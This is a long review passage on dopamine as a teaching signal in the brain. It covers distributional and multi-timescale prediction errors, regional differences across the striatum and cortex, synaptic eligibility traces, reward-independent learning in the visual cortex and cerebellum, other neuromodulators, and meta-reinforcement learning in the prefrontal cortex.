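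Researchers also haven't settled whether the striatum needs more than one error signal to learn a distribution. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* compares two possibilities. The brain might combine the D1 and D2 predictions and train both cell types with one error. If the predictions were 5.2 and 2.8, their average would be 4, and a reward of 6 would produce an error of +2 for both. Alternatively, each cell type might receive an error based on its own prediction, which in this example would be +0.8 for the D1 neurons and +3.2 for the D2 neurons. In the first case, a single broadcast would be enough because the unequal weighting would happen at the synapses. The differences that Dabney and colleagues found between dopamine neurons fit the second case better.

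Distributional coding replaces one number with a set of numbers, but it doesn't by itself imply that different regions receive different sets. Every region might receive the same mixture of optimistic and pessimistic signals. *Broadly-projecting mesolimbic dopamine neurons implement a distributional critic across the striatum* (Matias, 2025), a conference abstract, proposes an arrangement of this kind for dopamine neurons that branch widely.

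### Several discount rates at once

Dopamine neurons may also differ in how far ahead their predictions reach. Suppose a mouse expects one drop of water in one second, and a cue then signals that it will get two drops in three seconds instead. With a discount factor of 0.9 per second, the predicted value rises from 0.9 to about 1.46, producing a positive error. With a discount factor of 0.5, it falls from 0.5 to 0.25, producing a negative error, so a single error signal cannot represent both.

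Having several discount rates could also explain why people and animals tend to discount steeply at first and then more gently. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, modelled an agent as a collection of small learners, each with its own discount factor. For each learner, value falls by a constant fraction with every second of delay, but for the agent as a whole, that fraction shrinks as the delay grows. If we average the values from two learners with factors of 0.9 and 0.5, extending a delay from one second to two lowers the average by about 24%, while extending it from seven seconds to eight lowers it by about 11%.

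Masset and colleagues (2025) reported that single dopamine neurons in mice have different discount rates. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals* describes a gradient across the monkey midbrain. Presumed dopamine neurons towards its lower, inner part responded to cues according to several future rewards, while those towards its upper, outer part had a shorter horizon. An example neuron from the lower, inner part had a discount factor of 0.66, and one from the upper, outer part had a factor of 0, which means that only the immediate reward counts.

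The time horizon of dopamine signals may also depend on their target. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* measured dopamine in three parts of the rat striatum. From the ventral to the dorsomedial to the dorsolateral striatum, dopamine fluctuated faster, reflected a shorter history of past rewards, and discounted future rewards more steeply. This arrangement would make sense if the dorsolateral striatum handled quick movements and the ventral striatum handled longer pursuits such as searching for food.

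The mouse estimates from Campbell and colleagues do not fit this gradient, because they put the shortest horizon in the lateral nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. But these estimates are weak evidence against the rat result, because the regional differences were inconclusive and artificial stimulation of D1 neurons may not engage the whole circuit. The order of the regions still needs to be tested in one species with one method.

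### Prediction error mixed with stimulus intensity

Comparing dopamine signals in different regions across experiments is risky because the animals, sensors and tasks differ. Bouchard and colleagues avoided this problem by recording dopamine simultaneously in four brain regions in each of seven mice: the dorsal striatum, the lateral nucleus accumbens, the medial prefrontal cortex and the basolateral amygdala. The mice first learned that a tone predicted water. The team then added trials with water but no tone, a tone but no water, a puff of air alone, and a tone followed by a puff of air instead of water.

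In both parts of the striatum, dopamine largely behaved as the standard theory predicts. It rose more for unexpected than for expected water, and fell when expected water did not come. In the cortex and amygdala, expectation did not significantly change the dopamine response to water, and dopamine rose when expected water did not come.

The air puff raised dopamine in all four regions, even though the mice clearly disliked it. After a puff replaced the water, they licked less at the tone on the next two trials. Dopamine rose less for the puff than for water in the striatum, but more in the prefrontal cortex. Even in the striatum, then, dopamine did not signal a negative prediction error in response to an unpleasant event.

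Bouchard and colleagues explain these results with a sum of two terms:

dopamine = (a × stimulus intensity) + (b × prediction error)

Suppose water has an intensity of 1 and a prediction error of +1, while a puff has an intensity of 3 and an error of −1. A region that weights intensity by 0.5 and error by 1 responds to the water with 1.5 and to the puff with 0.5. A region that also weights intensity by 0.5 but weights error by only 0.2 responds with 0.7 and 1.3, so its response to the puff is larger. As in this example, the fitted weight on intensity did not differ significantly between the four regions, while the weight on prediction error was larger in the striatum. Measurements in three further regions suggested a gradient in the weight on prediction error relative to intensity, from highest in the olfactory tubercle, at the bottom of the striatum, to lowest in the medial prefrontal cortex.

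The two-term explanation also fits the early burst that Dabney and colleagues excluded. A neuron can respond to the physical impact of a drop before the drop's value is clear. In the photometry data, the intensity term led the error term by only 50 milliseconds on average, but the sensor responds too slowly to separate the two well.

Comparing the physical strength of a puff and a drop of water rests partly on assumption, since they act on the senses differently. The terms for stimulus strength and prediction error were also hard to separate because the strongest stimulus was also the worst outcome. When the team repeated the analysis with the prediction error for every puff trial set to zero, this overlap shrank by about half and the regional differences remained. In another test, mice received unexpected drops of 0.3 to 10 microlitres. Dopamine followed drop size less consistently in the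 cortex and amygdala than in the striatum. This supports the regional difference, but does not completely isolate value, because a bigger drop is also a stronger stimulus.

Dopamine rose in the cortex and amygdala when an expected drop of water was missing. Neither term readily explains this, because a missing drop has no physical intensity and its prediction error is negative. The rise may reflect surprise, which the model leaves out. Or dopamine may still have been fading after the tone, since the signal changes slowly in these two regions.

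Trial-to-trial fluctuations in dopamine are separate evidence against a uniform broadcast. Before any stimulus, dopamine in the two striatal regions rose and fell together, as did dopamine in the cortex and amygdala, but the team found no such link between the two pairs. Unexpected water and the tone that predicted water strengthened the correlations between several pairs of regions. Many regions therefore probably share part of the reward signal, in addition to having more local signals.

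### Different signals in neighbouring parts of the striatum

In primates, a band of fibres divides most of the striatum into the caudate nucleus and the putamen. Yan and colleagues showed two macaques pictures that predicted a liquid reward with a probability of 1, 0.5 or 0, and measured dopamine in the front of each structure.

In the putamen, dopamine rose most when a reward followed the picture that signalled a 0.5 probability of reward, and fell below its starting level when no reward followed that picture. In the caudate, dopamine tracked the value of the picture, but its response to the outcome did not differ significantly between the four combinations of picture and outcome. A full temporal-difference signal should appear at both the picture and the outcome, because a reward with a probability of 0.5 remains partly unexpected until it comes.

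The result comes from seven sessions in the putamen and eight in the caudate, so a small outcome signal in the caudate could have been missed. But a direct comparison found that dopamine was significantly less related to outcome errors in the caudate than in the putamen. Anatomical evidence also supports a difference between the two structures. In two other monkeys, the team injected viruses that travel back along nerve fibres, using a different colour for each structure. The dopamine neurons supplying the caudate lay in separate clusters from those supplying the putamen, and in the monkey with the best-matched injection sites, almost none carried both colours. These neurons do not send one shared signal to both structures, however widely they branch within their own target.

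The learning loops may be separate as well. When Campbell and colleagues trained mice with dopamine stimulation in the lateral nucleus accumbens, the value-like response to the odour developed there but not in the dorsal striatum. In the news report *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, Mesa (2026) presents the work as support for the standard prediction-error theory. The work also shows how the theory could hold within each loop without a single prediction error for the whole brain.

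### Threats and repeated actions

Dopamine seems least tied to reward in the tail of the striatum, its rear end. Menegas and colleagues (2018) found that dopamine activity there followed how new and how intense a stimulus was, but not its reward value. Mice without the dopamine neurons that supply the tail still drew back from a threatening stimulus at first, but unlike other mice, they did not keep avoiding it. Mice also avoided the option that led to stimulation of the dopamine fibres in the tail. Dopamine can therefore make an animal repeat an action or teach it to avoid something, depending on which part of the striatum it acts on.

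Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) propose a different signal for the same region, an action prediction error. This is the difference between the action an animal takes, counted as 1, and how strongly the situation predicted that action. If a mouse has only recently started turning right when it hears a high-pitched sound, the prediction might be 0.2, so turning right gives an error of 0.8. After many repetitions, the prediction approaches 1 and the error approaches 0. The calculation doesn't include reward, so the signal strengthens whatever the animal does often, good or bad.

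In mice that chose a direction according to a sound, dopamine in the tail fitted this description, and manipulating it affected learning. An animal could not learn from such a signal alone which action brings reward, but the signal could stabilise an action that reward had already selected, much as practice makes a route automatic. Both accounts of the tail may be right if it receives several dopamine signals or if its parts differ. A lecture outline from Princeton University (2026) lists both threat learning and decisions about sounds among the tail's functions.

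### Errors about neutral events

The tail might be an exception. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, therefore looked for errors unrelated to reward in regions where dopamine does signal reward prediction errors. They measured dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens and in the dorsomedial striatum of 14 rats, using a procedure called sensory preconditioning:

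1. Cue A came before cue B, and cue C before cue D. None of them led to anything.
2. B came with food, and D without it.
3. The rats met A and C again. A rat that had learned that A leads to B could infer that A might lead to food.

In the first stage, all four cues initially raised dopamine, even though every cue had a value of zero and the temporal-difference error should therefore have been zero. The response faded with repetition, as a response to novelty would. It also faded faster and further for B and D, which another cue predicted, than for A and C, which no cue predicted. In the second stage, the same recording sites showed ordinary reward prediction errors, more clearly in the accumbens than in the dorsomedial striatum.

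The team used two smaller groups of rats to rule out simpler explanations. In five rats, they reversed the order of the cues within each pair after training. The response to B and D returned at once when those cues came first, so it had not merely worn out. In six rats, they swapped the second cues, so that A led to D and C led to B. Dopamine rose after the second cue, even though both cues were familiar and a cue was due at that moment.

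Defenders of the standard theory can reply that new cues have value because they might turn out to be useful. A could then take on some of B's novelty value, which would explain why the response to B faded faster. Costa and colleagues answer that the response to A should then have grown, as the response to a cue for food does, and it didn't. The exchanged partners are even harder to explain this way, because B and D were equally familiar and should have had about the same value, so replacing one with the other should hardly have changed the value of what followed. However, this evidence comes from six rats, and the team measured the response between one and three seconds after the cue, a window they chose because it came later than the others.

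The third stage gave mixed results. Rats with a working orbitofrontal cortex visited the food port more during A than during C, so they had learned the pairs. Their dopamine responses to A and C did not differ, although earlier recordings of spikes had shown a stronger response to A. Silencing the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex removed the preference for A and reduced the accumbens response to A alone. Among the rats with a working orbitofrontal cortex, those whose responses to the predicted cues had shrunk most also inferred best, but the group had only six rats. Costa and colleagues cite earlier optogenetic work showing that dopamine neurons can cause this kind of learning, and their own recordings show that the signal has the form of an error.

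### An error for each feature

Lee and colleagues (2024) try to explain much of this variety with one framework. They keep the idea that dopamine trains the brain to predict a single reward, but divide the prediction by features, such as a sound, a position or an action. In their model, each dopamine neuron computes the error for the value that its own features contribute, and the errors of all the neurons add up to the ordinary prediction error.

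Suppose a tone contributes a value of 6 and a light contributes 4. If both come on unexpectedly, the tone's dopamine neuron has an error of +6 and the light's neuron +4. If only the light comes on, the errors are 0 and +4. An observer who recorded only the tone's neuron would conclude that it did not respond to the light's value. An unexpected reward is not tied to either feature, so if the neurons share it equally, they respond alike.

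This theory can explain why neurons differ in their responses to cues and movements while most respond to unexpected reward. It has more trouble explaining responses to neutral cues, because a feature that contributes no value produces no error, however the neurons divide the features. Costa and colleagues argue that their data are hard to explain with models that split the reward prediction error into separate channels. The theory also has trouble explaining why an air puff raises dopamine in all four recorded regions. The separate errors may differ in sign, but their sum should be negative if the puff makes the animal's prospects worse. This doesn't refute the theory, since the four regions are only part of the system, but the negative errors would have to occur in the parts that weren't recorded.

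The theory's weakness is that a defender can always add another feature. They could explain a neuron's response to a neutral sound by proposing that novelty is a feature with value, or its response to a movement by proposing that effort is. To test the theory fairly, experimenters would have to identify a neuron's features in one task and then predict its response in another. They could find dopamine neurons that respond to a tone because it predicts food, and then feed the animal until the food is worth little. The same tone would then have less value, so the response should shrink in proportion. Neurons that kept responding fully would count against the theory, as would an action signal that stayed the same however much reward the action brought. Experimenters could also test the theory anatomically. A neuron that computes the error for a feature should connect to cells that represent the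 same feature, because otherwise its error would train the wrong synapses.

*Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* proposes another single framework. In its model, stored values fade at a rate that changes gradually across the striatum, so the same learning rule produces different dopamine patterns. This gradient could explain why dopamine ramps or lasts longer in one region than in another. It would not explain a prediction error about an event without value, because there would be no stored value to fade.

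### One reward or one error?

A brain can compute many different error signals from a single reward. In distributional learning, learning with several discount rates and the feature theory, every error is calculated from the same reward, and the errors differ because the predictions differ. The evidence for these differences is good where experimenters recorded single dopamine neurons, as Dabney and colleagues did. This evidence counts against a scalar teaching signal, meaning one number for all targets, but it leaves open whether the brain combines food, water and other rewards into a scalar reward.

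The dopamine signals about threats, repeated actions and neutral cues train the brain on something other than reward. If these findings hold up, dopamine resembles a vector of teaching signals, each measuring something different, more than the single score of a standard reinforcement learner or even the several scores of an agent with several objectives. Such an agent still learns only from how well it does on each objective, whereas the cues in the first stage of sensory preconditioning served no objective the rats had.

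The evidence that dopamine carries a reward prediction error is strongest in the nucleus accumbens and parts of the dorsal striatum, where several laboratories have found this signal with different methods. For the medial prefrontal cortex and the amygdala, the most direct comparison so far comes from one laboratory and seven mice. It suggests that dopamine in these regions depends more on the strength of a stimulus than on whether the stimulus was better than expected. Finding dopamine in a region, or even a rise in dopamine when water arrives, therefore does not establish that the region receives a reward prediction error.

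## Which synapses dopamine trains, and what other regions learn from

Dopamine can drive learning in a region only if it changes the region's synapses. The evidence for such changes is strongest in the striatum, where dopamine's effect on a synapse depends on the recent activity of the neurons on both sides of it. Much of the cortex and the cerebellum can learn from other signals, and some of that learning needs no reward.

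### Three conditions for changing a synapse

The striatum receives much of its input from the cortex. Under the three-factor rule, a synapse between a cortical neuron and a striatal neuron changes if both neurons fire and dopamine then moves away from its usual level. Lindsey, Markowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning*, write the rule as

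change in strength = f(δ) × y × x

Here x is the activity of the cortical neuron, y is the activity of the striatal neuron, δ is the amount of dopamine above or below baseline, and f describes how that type of striatal neuron responds to dopamine.

Suppose one cortical neuron responds to a tone and another to a light, while one striatal neuron promotes turning left and another turning right. A mouse hears the tone, turns left and gets water. The tone neuron and the left-turn neuron each have an activity of 1, the other two have 0, and f(δ) is 0.1. The synapse from the tone neuron to the left-turn neuron gains 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1. The other three synapses gain nothing, because at least one of the neurons each connects is silent. Dopamine can therefore reach all four synapses but strengthen only the one that links the tone to turning left.

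The formula leaves out time. Water usually comes after the neurons that caused the turn have stopped firing, so the synapse has to keep a record of their activity until the dopamine arrives. Theorists call this record an eligibility trace.

### How long the trace lasts

Yagishita, Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues measured the trace in slices of mouse nucleus accumbens (*A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity*, 2014). They studied spines on D1 neurons only. Spines are the tiny bulbs on a neuron's branches that receive most of its excitatory input and grow when a synapse strengthens.

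A laser released glutamate, the brain's main excitatory messenger, at a single spine, and an electrode then made the neuron fire three spikes. The team repeated this pairing ten times within a second, and ran this one-second series 15 times. Flashes of blue light made nearby fibres release dopamine at a chosen time relative to each series. Spines grew markedly only if dopamine came between 0.3 and 2 seconds after the glutamate.

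Yagishita's doctoral thesis on the same experiments reports each delay separately. Growth was significantly greater than with pairing alone only when dopamine was released 0.6 or 1 second after the pairing began, and the effect was largest at 0.6 seconds. Dopamine released one second before the pairing began, at the same moment, or five seconds after did not significantly increase growth. The pairing was a series that lasted one second, so dopamine at 0.6 seconds arrived while it was still going on. The edges of the window are therefore less certain than its centre. When the team stimulated the incoming fibres electrically and measured synaptic strength directly, the synapses strengthened with a delay of 0.6 seconds, but not with 0 or 2.

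The thesis also traces the chemistry:

1. The neuron's spikes let in calcium, which primes an enzyme.
2. Dopamine then acts on D1 receptors, and the primed enzyme makes a messenger molecule called cAMP.
3. In the neuron's thin outer branches, a second enzyme quickly destroys cAMP. Enough builds up only if the spikes came shortly before the dopamine.
4. The cAMP activates a protein that releases a brake on another enzyme, CaMKII, which makes the spine grow.

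The first three steps affect neighbouring spines too, but CaMKII became active only in the spine that had received glutamate. This is how dopamine can spread through the tissue yet change one synapse without changing the one beside it. A drug that blocks D1 receptors prevented the growth, while a D2 blocker did not.

The window is short compared with many real-life delays between an action and its reward. The thesis cites behavioural studies in which natural rewards reinforced an action effectively if they followed it within about four seconds. Temporal-difference learning can bridge longer gaps, because a cue that predicts the reward can itself trigger dopamine soon enough after the action to fall within the window.

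Brain slices are also an artificial setting, but there is some evidence from whole animals. *Modulation of Spike-Timing Dependent Plasticity*, a 2018 review, describes experiments in anaesthetised rodents in which pairing the two neurons' spikes weakened the synapse whichever neuron fired first. Pairing could also strengthen synapses, but only if the experimenters triggered bursts of dopamine or altered the chemistry with drugs.

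### Opposite effects through two receptors

D1 neurons promote actions, and D2 neurons suppress them. After the neurons on both sides of a synapse have fired, a rise in dopamine strengthens the synapse if the receiving neuron is D1, and a fall strengthens it if the receiving neuron is D2. Urakubo, Yagishita and colleagues (2020), in *Signaling models for dopamine-dependent temporal contiguity in striatal synaptic plasticity*, simulated the chemistry and predicted that in D2 neurons, too, the dopamine dip must follow the activity within a short time window.

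The division may be less clean than this. *Modulation of the glutamatergic transmission by Dopamine*, a 2015 review, describes one kind of synaptic weakening that depends on D2 receptors but has been found in both cell types, possibly because dopamine acts on D2 receptors on a third type of cell, which releases acetylcholine onto both.

Lindsey and colleagues show that learning can go wrong in the simplest version of an intuitive model, in which D1 neurons learn from success what to do and D2 neurons learn from failure what to avoid. Suppose that when a mouse turns left, the active cells are the D1 neurons that promote turning left and the D2 neurons that suppress turning right. The turn brings a puff of air, and dopamine dips. If the dip weakens the active D1 synapses by 0.5 and strengthens the active D2 synapses by 1, the drive to turn left falls by 0.5 but the drive to turn right falls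 by 1, so the mouse becomes more likely to turn left again.

One proposal is that once the animal has chosen an action, a copy of the command excites both the D1 neurons that promote that action and the D2 neurons that suppress it. Because the copy excites both types equally, it doesn't alter the choice already under way. If dopamine dips after a left turn, the drive to turn left then falls by 1.5 and the drive to turn right stays the same. Recordings from freely moving mice support the prediction that these D1 and D2 neurons are active together.

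With this arrangement, the striatum could also learn from actions that another part of the brain initiated. This would require dopamine to combine a reward prediction error with an action prediction error like the one proposed for the tail of the striatum. Lindsey and colleagues report a sign of this combination in dopamine recordings from the dorsolateral striatum. The three-factor rule is well supported, but which neurons must be active for it to produce sensible behaviour is still a matter of theory.

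### Where dopamine fibres reach the cortex

The cortex receives far fewer dopamine fibres than the striatum, and their distribution differs between species. Berger, Gaspar and Verney (1991) compared rodents with primates in *Dopaminergic innervation of the cerebral cortex*. The broad pattern is as follows, with each density relative to the rest of the cortex:

| Part of the cortex | Rats and mice | Monkeys and humans |
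|---|---|---|
| Medial prefrontal and anterior cingulate | Dense | Dense |
| Motor | Sparse | Among the densest |
| Parietal and temporal association areas | Mostly sparse | Moderate |
| Primary visual | Very sparse | Sparse |

Evidence from the mouse motor cortex may therefore understate dopamine's role in the human motor cortex. The visual cortex is a safer comparison because it has few dopamine fibres in both species.

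Dopamine fibres can matter for learning even where they are sparse, as in the motor cortex. Hosp and colleagues (2011) destroyed the midbrain dopamine neurons that supply this region in rats. The rats then failed to improve at reaching for food with a forepaw until the team injected their motor cortex with L-dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. Rats that had already learned the skill kept it after the same damage.

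Dopamine can also change synapses outside the striatum. *Updating dopamine reward signals*, a 2013 review, lists evidence from the frontal cortex, hippocampus and amygdala. In *Retroactive modulation of spike timing-dependent plasticity by dopamine*, Brzosko, Schultz and Paulsen paired spikes in slices of mouse hippocampus in a way that normally weakens a synapse. When they added dopamine after the pairing, the synapse strengthened instead. The hippocampus therefore also has an eligibility trace, at least when researchers supply the dopamine.

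Roshgadol and colleagues found that dopamine fades ten times more slowly in the prefrontal cortex than in the striatum, which creates a further problem. Suppose that dopamine halves every 0.3 seconds in the striatum and every 3 seconds in the prefrontal cortex, and that an animal makes an irrelevant movement one second after a reward. Suppose also that synapses become sensitive to dopamine 0.3 seconds after they are active. When the synapses active during the movement become sensitive, about 5% of the original dopamine is left in the striatum, compared with 74% in the prefrontal cortex. In the prefrontal cortex, the movement would therefore get much of the credit for a reward that came before it.

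Dopamine that lingers like this seems poorly suited to marking one action among several. It could still adjust synapses over many trials, because the effects of irrelevant movements would average out, or it could set how readily a whole area learns. The time window may also be different in the prefrontal cortex, since the estimate of 0.3 to 2 seconds comes from the nucleus accumbens.

### Learning with almost no dopamine

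Richard Palmiter's laboratory bred mice that cannot make dopamine to test whether learning needs it at all. These mice hardly move, eat or drink, and they starve within weeks of birth unless they receive daily L-dopa, which restores dopamine for several hours. Once the drug wears off, they can still swallow food placed in their mouths, and they prefer sweet water to plain.

Mice without dopamine move too little to show what they have learned in a maze. In *Distinguishing whether dopamine regulates liking, wanting, and/or learning about rewards*, Robinson and colleagues (2005) therefore gave dopamine-deficient mice caffeine, which makes them active without restoring dopamine, and trained them in a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. When the mice later received L-dopa, which restores dopamine, they behaved as if they already knew where the food was. The researchers concluded that mice need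 dopamine to seek a reward, but not to like it or learn about it.

This is strong evidence that not all reward learning needs dopamine, with two reservations. Caffeine blocks receptors that are plentiful on D2 neurons and act through cAMP, so it may have replaced part of dopamine's effect in the striatum. Also, an animal can learn where food is in a maze as a fact about the place, perhaps with its hippocampus, and use that knowledge later when it wants to eat.

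A lack of dopamine impairs other kinds of learning more. Darvas and colleagues (2014) found that mice with about 5% of the normal dopamine in the striatum were very slow to learn to approach when a cue signalled food, and that L-dopa largely corrected this. In mice with no dopamine, restoring it to the ventral striatum alone was enough for this learning. Restoring it to the dorsal striatum alone was enough only if the mice first had to act on the cue to earn food. The two sets of results are compatible if dopamine trains the tendency to respond to a cue and other systems can store where the food is.

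### The cerebellum's error signal

Doya's *What are the computations of the cerebellum, the basal ganglia and the cerebral cortex?* (1999) describes a general version of this division of labour in machine learning terms. In this scheme, the basal ganglia use reinforcement learning, the cerebellum uses supervised learning and the cortex uses unsupervised learning. An archer who hears only "hit" or "miss" gets a reinforcement signal, while one who is told that the arrow went ten centimetres too far left gets a supervised one.

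The cerebellum's wiring suits supervised learning. Its Purkinje cells each receive input from more than 100,000 parallel fibres, which carry information about the situation, and from a single climbing fibre. Suppose an animal hears a tone and a fraction of a second later feels a puff of air on its eye. The puff makes the climbing fibre fire, which weakens the parallel-fibre synapses that the tone had just activated. Purkinje cells normally inhibit the neurons that trigger a blink. After enough repetitions, the tone drives these Purkinje cells less, they pause, and the eye closes just before the puff arrives. This learning involves no reward, and its error signal is specific because a climbing fibre that responds to a puff at the eye trains the cells that control the eyelid.

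Climbing fibres can, however, respond to reward. Kostadinov and colleagues (2019) trained mice to earn a reward on a visual task and found that climbing fibres signalled when a reward was expected, when it came and when it failed to come. As the mice learned, the responses to predictable rewards shrank, as those of dopamine neurons do. Heffley and Hull (2019) found reward-predicting signals in three areas of the lateral cerebellum.

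These findings complicate Doya's division but do not overturn it. In Kostadinov's mice, a reward excited the climbing fibres of some narrow zones of the cerebellum and suppressed those of others, so the zones did not share a single reward signal. A supervised learner can also learn to predict reward, just as it can learn to predict a puff of air, and the cerebellum may be learning when water will come so that the mouse can time its licks. Recordings of climbing fibres cannot show whether the cerebellum is doing this or learning by reinforcement. The cerebellum could also influence reward learning elsewhere, since Carta and colleagues (2019) showed that it sends fibres to the ventral tegmental area and that mice find stimulation of these fibres rewarding.

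### What the visual cortex learns without reward

Many experiments have found that neurons in the sensory cortex distinguish two stimuli better after an animal learns to respond to one of them for a reward. The change might come from the reward or from seeing the stimuli many times. Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025) separated these two possibilities in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*.

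Their mice ran through virtual corridors whose walls showed different natural textures, such as leaves or circles. One group was thirsty and could get water in one of two corridors. After about two weeks, these mice licked in anticipation only in that corridor. A second group saw the same corridors for a similar time but was not thirsty and received no water. A third group saw only stripes. The team recorded about 20,000 to 90,000 neurons at a time and counted how many responded clearly more to one texture than to the other.

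In the medial visual areas, which lie towards the middle of the brain, this share rose in the four rewarded mice (p = 0.007) and in the nine unrewarded ones (p = 0.0003). It did not change significantly in the three mice that had seen stripes (p = 0.32), so running through corridors was not enough to raise it. In the primary visual cortex, the share did not change significantly in any group. The team later added a corridor with a different piece of the same leaf photograph, and never rewarded it. The medial areas came to distinguish it from the first leaf corridor in both the rewarded and unrewarded mice, although the distinction was useful only to the thirsty mice.

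One signal did depend on reward. In the anterior visual areas of the trained mice, some neurons became active in the rewarded corridor several seconds before the first lick and became inactive when the water came. The number of these neurons increased with training in the rewarded mice (p = 0.007) but not in the unrewarded mice (p = 0.71).

The difference between the areas is less clear than this suggests. Zhong and colleagues write that texture selectivity in the anterior areas changed only with reward, but the p-values they list for those areas are below 0.05 in both groups. They did not correct for the number of tests. With four rewarded mice, they also could not have detected a small extra effect of reward in the medial areas.

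A further experiment tested whether the unrewarded exposure helped the mice learn later. Eleven mice ran through textured corridors for ten days without reward, seven ran through striped ones, and five had no exposure to either. All then trained for five days with water in one textured corridor. On the second day, the first on which they had to lick to get the water, mice that already knew the textures told the corridors apart better than untrained mice (p = 0.006) and mice that knew only stripes (p = 0.03). By the fifth day the groups no longer differed. Exposure therefore sped up later reward learning, but the comparison with the striped group, which isolates the effect of the particular textures, was significant on only one of the five days.

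The experiment shows that the visual cortex can reorganise itself without water or food rewards. Dopamine may still have been involved, because the team did not measure it. Costa and colleagues found that new cues raise dopamine even when no reward follows, and mice may enjoy running, which could also raise it. However, the visual cortex has few dopamine fibres, so dopamine probably did not directly train so many neurons there.

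Work with artificial networks also supports unsupervised learning. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* (2023) compared recordings from mice with networks trained in different ways. The best match was a network that had learned from unlabelled images. A network's skill at naming objects did not predict how well it matched the mouse cortex, although it does predict the match in primates. A good match is only indirect evidence about how the mouse cortex learned.

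Reward may still contribute to learning in primary visual cortex. Henschke, Dylda and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Association Enhances Stimulus-Specific Representations in Primary Visual Cortex*, report that pairing a stimulus with reward strengthened its representation there, whereas Zhong and colleagues saw little change in that area. The two teams used different tasks and measures, which may explain the disagreement.

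### Other chemicals that carry news of an outcome

If reward does shape the sensory cortex, the signal could be acetylcholine rather than dopamine. Neurons at the base of the forebrain send acetylcholine to the whole cortex. Hangya and colleagues (2015) recorded identified neurons of this type in mice and found that they responded to rewards and punishments within about 18 milliseconds, and more strongly when the outcome was unexpected. In work cited by Souza and colleagues, learning the delay before a reward depended on acetylcholine fibres in the primary visual cortex.

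Noradrenaline, which comes mainly from a small brainstem nucleus called the locus coeruleus, also signals outcomes. Breton-Provencher and colleagues (2022) trained mice to press a lever after some tones and not after others. Noradrenaline neurons fired after the outcome. After a punished mistake, this signal spread widely through the cortex and improved the mouse's performance on the next trial. Silencing the locus coeruleus removed this improvement.

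Serotonin neurons respond to rewards and punishments over periods from under a second to several minutes, according to Cohen and colleagues (2015). Grossman and colleagues (2022), from the same laboratory, partly silenced these neurons in mice that chose between two sources of water. The mice became worse at adjusting how fast they learned when the chances of reward changed.

These chemicals may control how the brain learns more than what it learns. *Social impact and governance of AI and neurotechnologies* (Doya, Ema and colleagues, 2022) repeats Doya's earlier suggestion that the chemicals tune the settings of a learning algorithm, such as its learning rate, its discount factor and how often it tries something other than the best option it knows. The serotonin result fits this suggestion well. The noradrenaline and acetylcholine results fit less well, because a signal about a particular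 outcome that arrives within a fraction of a second could also affect what the brain learns.

### A network that learns how to learn

In the theories described so far, an animal learns from reward by changing synapses. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang et al., 2018) proposes that the prefrontal cortex can also learn from reward without changing them. The paper's model is a recurrent network, whose neurons feed back on each other so that its activity carries information from one moment to the next. The network receives sensory input, its last action and the last reward.

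Suppose the network faces two levers, one that gives a reward 80% of the time and one that does so 20% of the time. The better lever changes from game to game. Over thousands of games, prediction errors, which play the role of dopamine, slowly adjust the network's connections. A fixed preference for one lever can't succeed across these games, so training favours connections that make the next choice depend on recent results. The researchers then freeze the connections. In a new game, the network tries both levers and soon settles on the better one. Its activity holds the running estimate of each lever's value that a standard learner would store in its synapses.

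The fast procedure can differ from the slow one that produced it. Wang and colleagues used a model-free method to train the network on a two-step task like the one Miller and colleagues gave rats, but the trained network chose as if it used a model of which first choice leads to which second stage. Other simulations reproduced results from experiments on monkeys and people, including dopamine responses to values that an animal could only have inferred.

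Simulations show that the idea could work. Hattori and colleagues (2023) tested it in mice that chose between two options whose chances of reward kept changing. Over many sessions, the mice became better at learning from each result. Blocking CaMKII, the enzyme that makes spines grow, in the orbitofrontal cortex impaired this slow improvement. In expert mice, the same block did not impair learning from trial to trial, but silencing the region did. The experts therefore needed the region's activity but not this kind of change at its synapses, as the theory predicts. The experiment did not test whether dopamine drives the slow improvement.

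A comparison of people and macaques is also consistent with the theory, though it was not designed to test it. In *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior*, Sang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scanned both species during tasks in which the rewarded option occasionally switched. Prediction errors appeared in largely the same regions in both. But in a version where a single missing reward proved that the rewarded option had switched, people changed their choice after 96% of unrewarded trials, while the three macaques did so after 71%. Activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex also contributed about seven times as much to predicting the next choice in people as in macaques. Similar error signals can evidently accompany very different speeds of adjustment, and the difference may lie in how the prefrontal cortex has learned to use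 them.

The weakest part of the theory is its claim that dopamine slowly trains the network. Wang and colleagues trained their network with backpropagation, an algorithm that works out how much each connection contributed to an error. Dopamine spreads through the tissue and cannot deliver that information. In the medial prefrontal cortex of mice, Bouchard and colleagues found that dopamine followed the strength of a stimulus more than the prediction error. Dopamine also fades slowly there. The model treats the prefrontal cortex, the striatum and the thalamus as one network, so the precise learning could happen at synapses in the striatum, with slower changes in the cortex. To test this, experimenters would have to block dopamine in each region separately while animals learn how to learn.

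## Responses to reward across the whole brain

Neurons in the primary visual cortex and the cerebellum respond to reward or to its approach, although the first receives few dopamine fibres and the second, in the standard account, has its own error signal. Three experiments between 2006 and 2017 found reward signals where few researchers had looked for them, and in 2025 a much larger experiment found them almost everywhere in the mouse brain. It is less clear how many of these responses are to reward itself and how many come from what an animal does when reward arrives.

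### Early signs in unexpected places

In 2006 Marshall Shuler and Mark Bear reported that neurons in the primary visual cortex of rats can signal the time until a reward. The rats wore goggles that flashed light into one eye or the other. Water came soon after a flash to one eye and later after a flash to the other. Before training, the neurons responded only to the light. After training, many of them changed their activity until about when water was due, and that time depended on which eye had received the flash.

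*Visual Cues Predictive of Behaviorally Neutral Outcomes* (Monk, Allard and Hussain Shuler, 2021) describes three forms of this activity. Some neurons fire more until the expected time of reward, some fire less until then, and some fire most around that time. The water itself does not activate the region in these experiments, so the neurons signal when reward is expected, not that it has arrived.

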